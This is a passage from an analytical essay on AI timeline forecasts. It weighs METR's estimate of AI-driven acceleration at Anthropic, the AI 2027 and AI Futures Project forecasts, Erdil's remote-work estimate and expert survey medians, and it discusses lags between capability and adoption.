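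Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, the company would have four times the research labour its people provide alone. OpenAI doesn't claim to be progressing four times as fast. It expects the pace of research to lag behind such figures because there are many potential bottlenecks, and says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

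The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and that its estimate is 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The estimate covers scores on well-specified tasks, which may not carry over to messier work.

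METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain it. That answers Todd's suggestion in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the leap made by Anthropic's Mythos model might come from one unusually large training run.

The figures fit together reasonably well. If the old pace is 1, AI has raised it to about 1.8. Claude's 26 per cent share of the work would raise it to at most 1.35, so AI would also have to make people about a third faster at everything else, which is believable. This is only a rough check, because model improvement isn't strictly proportional to the amount of research.

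The measurements weaken the case that computing power tightly limits AI progress. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from increasingly large training runs, and that this half continued at its old pace. Software progress would then have had to triple its pace for the overall pace to double. That seems hard to do if computing power for experiments was already the bottleneck, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers far more of it.

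But METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Readers can't check this because, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing from the public text. METR doesn't simply accept Anthropic's claims, though. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support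 its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

Human judgement may be the scarcest input. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing one step is easier than planning a year's work, but the share rose quickly.

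Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that research at Anthropic could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. A straight line from February's figure of under 1 per cent through August's 26 per cent reaches 90 per cent in about November 2027. An S-shaped curve like the one Griliches fitted to hybrid corn gets there by about February 2027 if its ceiling is 100 per cent. If some research tasks stay out of reach, the ceiling is lower and the curve may never get to 90. The dispute over research bottlenecks is about how high that ceiling is, and two early points on the curve are almost no evidence of its height.

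Computing power limits the pace of AI development even in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it. Companies or governments could also choose to limit the pace. OpenAI's chief scientist has said he hopes for a slowdown, whereas in the historical cases the makers of a technology were always trying to remove the limits on it.

### What do the published forecasts assume?

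*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of short timelines, is an April 2025 scenario by a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research, and progress accelerates sharply. Lifland said in a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the main events and dates were the ones the authors thought most likely, but he left open whether that meant the median or the mode (the single most likely date). When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode is earlier than the median, so readers who took 2027 as a median probably understood a bolder claim than some of the authors intended.

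Their later forecasts are for the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They thought events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

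Part of their reasoning uses METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Kokotajlo's median guess is that the Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year at 80 per cent success. In May 2026 the best model METR had measured reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Getting from there to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes a little over nine doublings. At his estimate of the current rate, four months per doubling, that would take about three years, until mid-2029. His median is a year earlier, so he must expect the doublings to speed up or give more weight to other evidence. Requiring a three-year horizon, as he did before, would delay the mid-2029 date by only about six months, while using his earlier doubling time of five and a half months would delay it by more than a year.

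Erdil estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely, and he uses sales by the chip maker NVIDIA to measure how much of it AI is replacing. If sales kept growing at their past rate, they would reach that sum in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. His median estimate is therefore that remote work will be fully automated in about 20 years, or roughly 2045, with a 30 per cent chance that this happens within ten years.

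The 17-year gap between Erdil's median and Kokotajlo's overstates their disagreement. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be able to do the work of one occupation at one company. Erdil bases his date on sales, so it already includes much of the lag between capability and adoption. They do disagree about research. Erdil doubts that automated researchers alone can speed up progress much, and *AI 2027* depends on them doing so.

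In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a good forecasting record) when AI would reach a broader milestone, which was to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that AI reaches the milestone this century, which the median member of each group thought 80 per cent likely. Treating the median expert as one person and including the 20 per cent chance that AI doesn't reach it this century moves the date to about 2057.

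| Forecast | What it dates | Median | Assumption about bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI replaces an AI company's software engineers (capability) | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | AI research speeds itself up, and adoption elsewhere doesn't matter |
| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work (close to wide use) | About 2045 | Computing power and data limit research, and sales growth slows |
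| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work (capability) | 2050, if this century | Varies with each panelist |

The panel was too cautious about at least one near-term question. The median expert expected the best time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is weak evidence about 2050, but it is a reason to be wary of the panel's longer-range forecasts.

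The experts also gave AI a 70 per cent chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040, ten years before their median date for the broad milestone. So they expect large effects before AI can do everything professionals do. The formula I = C + L leaves this out because it has a single capability date and a single lag. Each kind of work has its own, and AI can change the economy through the early ones before it affects the later ones.

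### What can a forecaster take from the cases?

Forecasters should allow for a lag after the capability date, even when the technology plainly works. Four of the historical limits already had a working remedy when the forecast was made but still took 8 to 22 years to overcome.

The 17-year median from the historical table is not a suitable value for L, because it is measured from a warning, not from the date when the technology worked. Strowger's switch connected calls in 1892, and about 45 years passed before half of Bell telephones had dials, although the operator limit took only 20 years to remove. The cases also come mostly from technologies that succeeded, so they can show that a lag of decades is possible, but estimating its probability requires other evidence.

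Electricity took decades to change factories, but that was a delay in adoption, so it is not a basis for predicting when AI will match professionals. It is also a mistake to infer that AI's effects will come soon because most past limits were overcome, since most of them were overcome well after people first complained of them.

The date to plan around depends on the decision. A student choosing a medical speciality should care mostly about the impact date, and therefore about payment rules and insurers, which affect it. A hospital worried about criminals using AI to break into its network should plan around the capability date, since attackers don't need anyone's approval and have little to reorganise.
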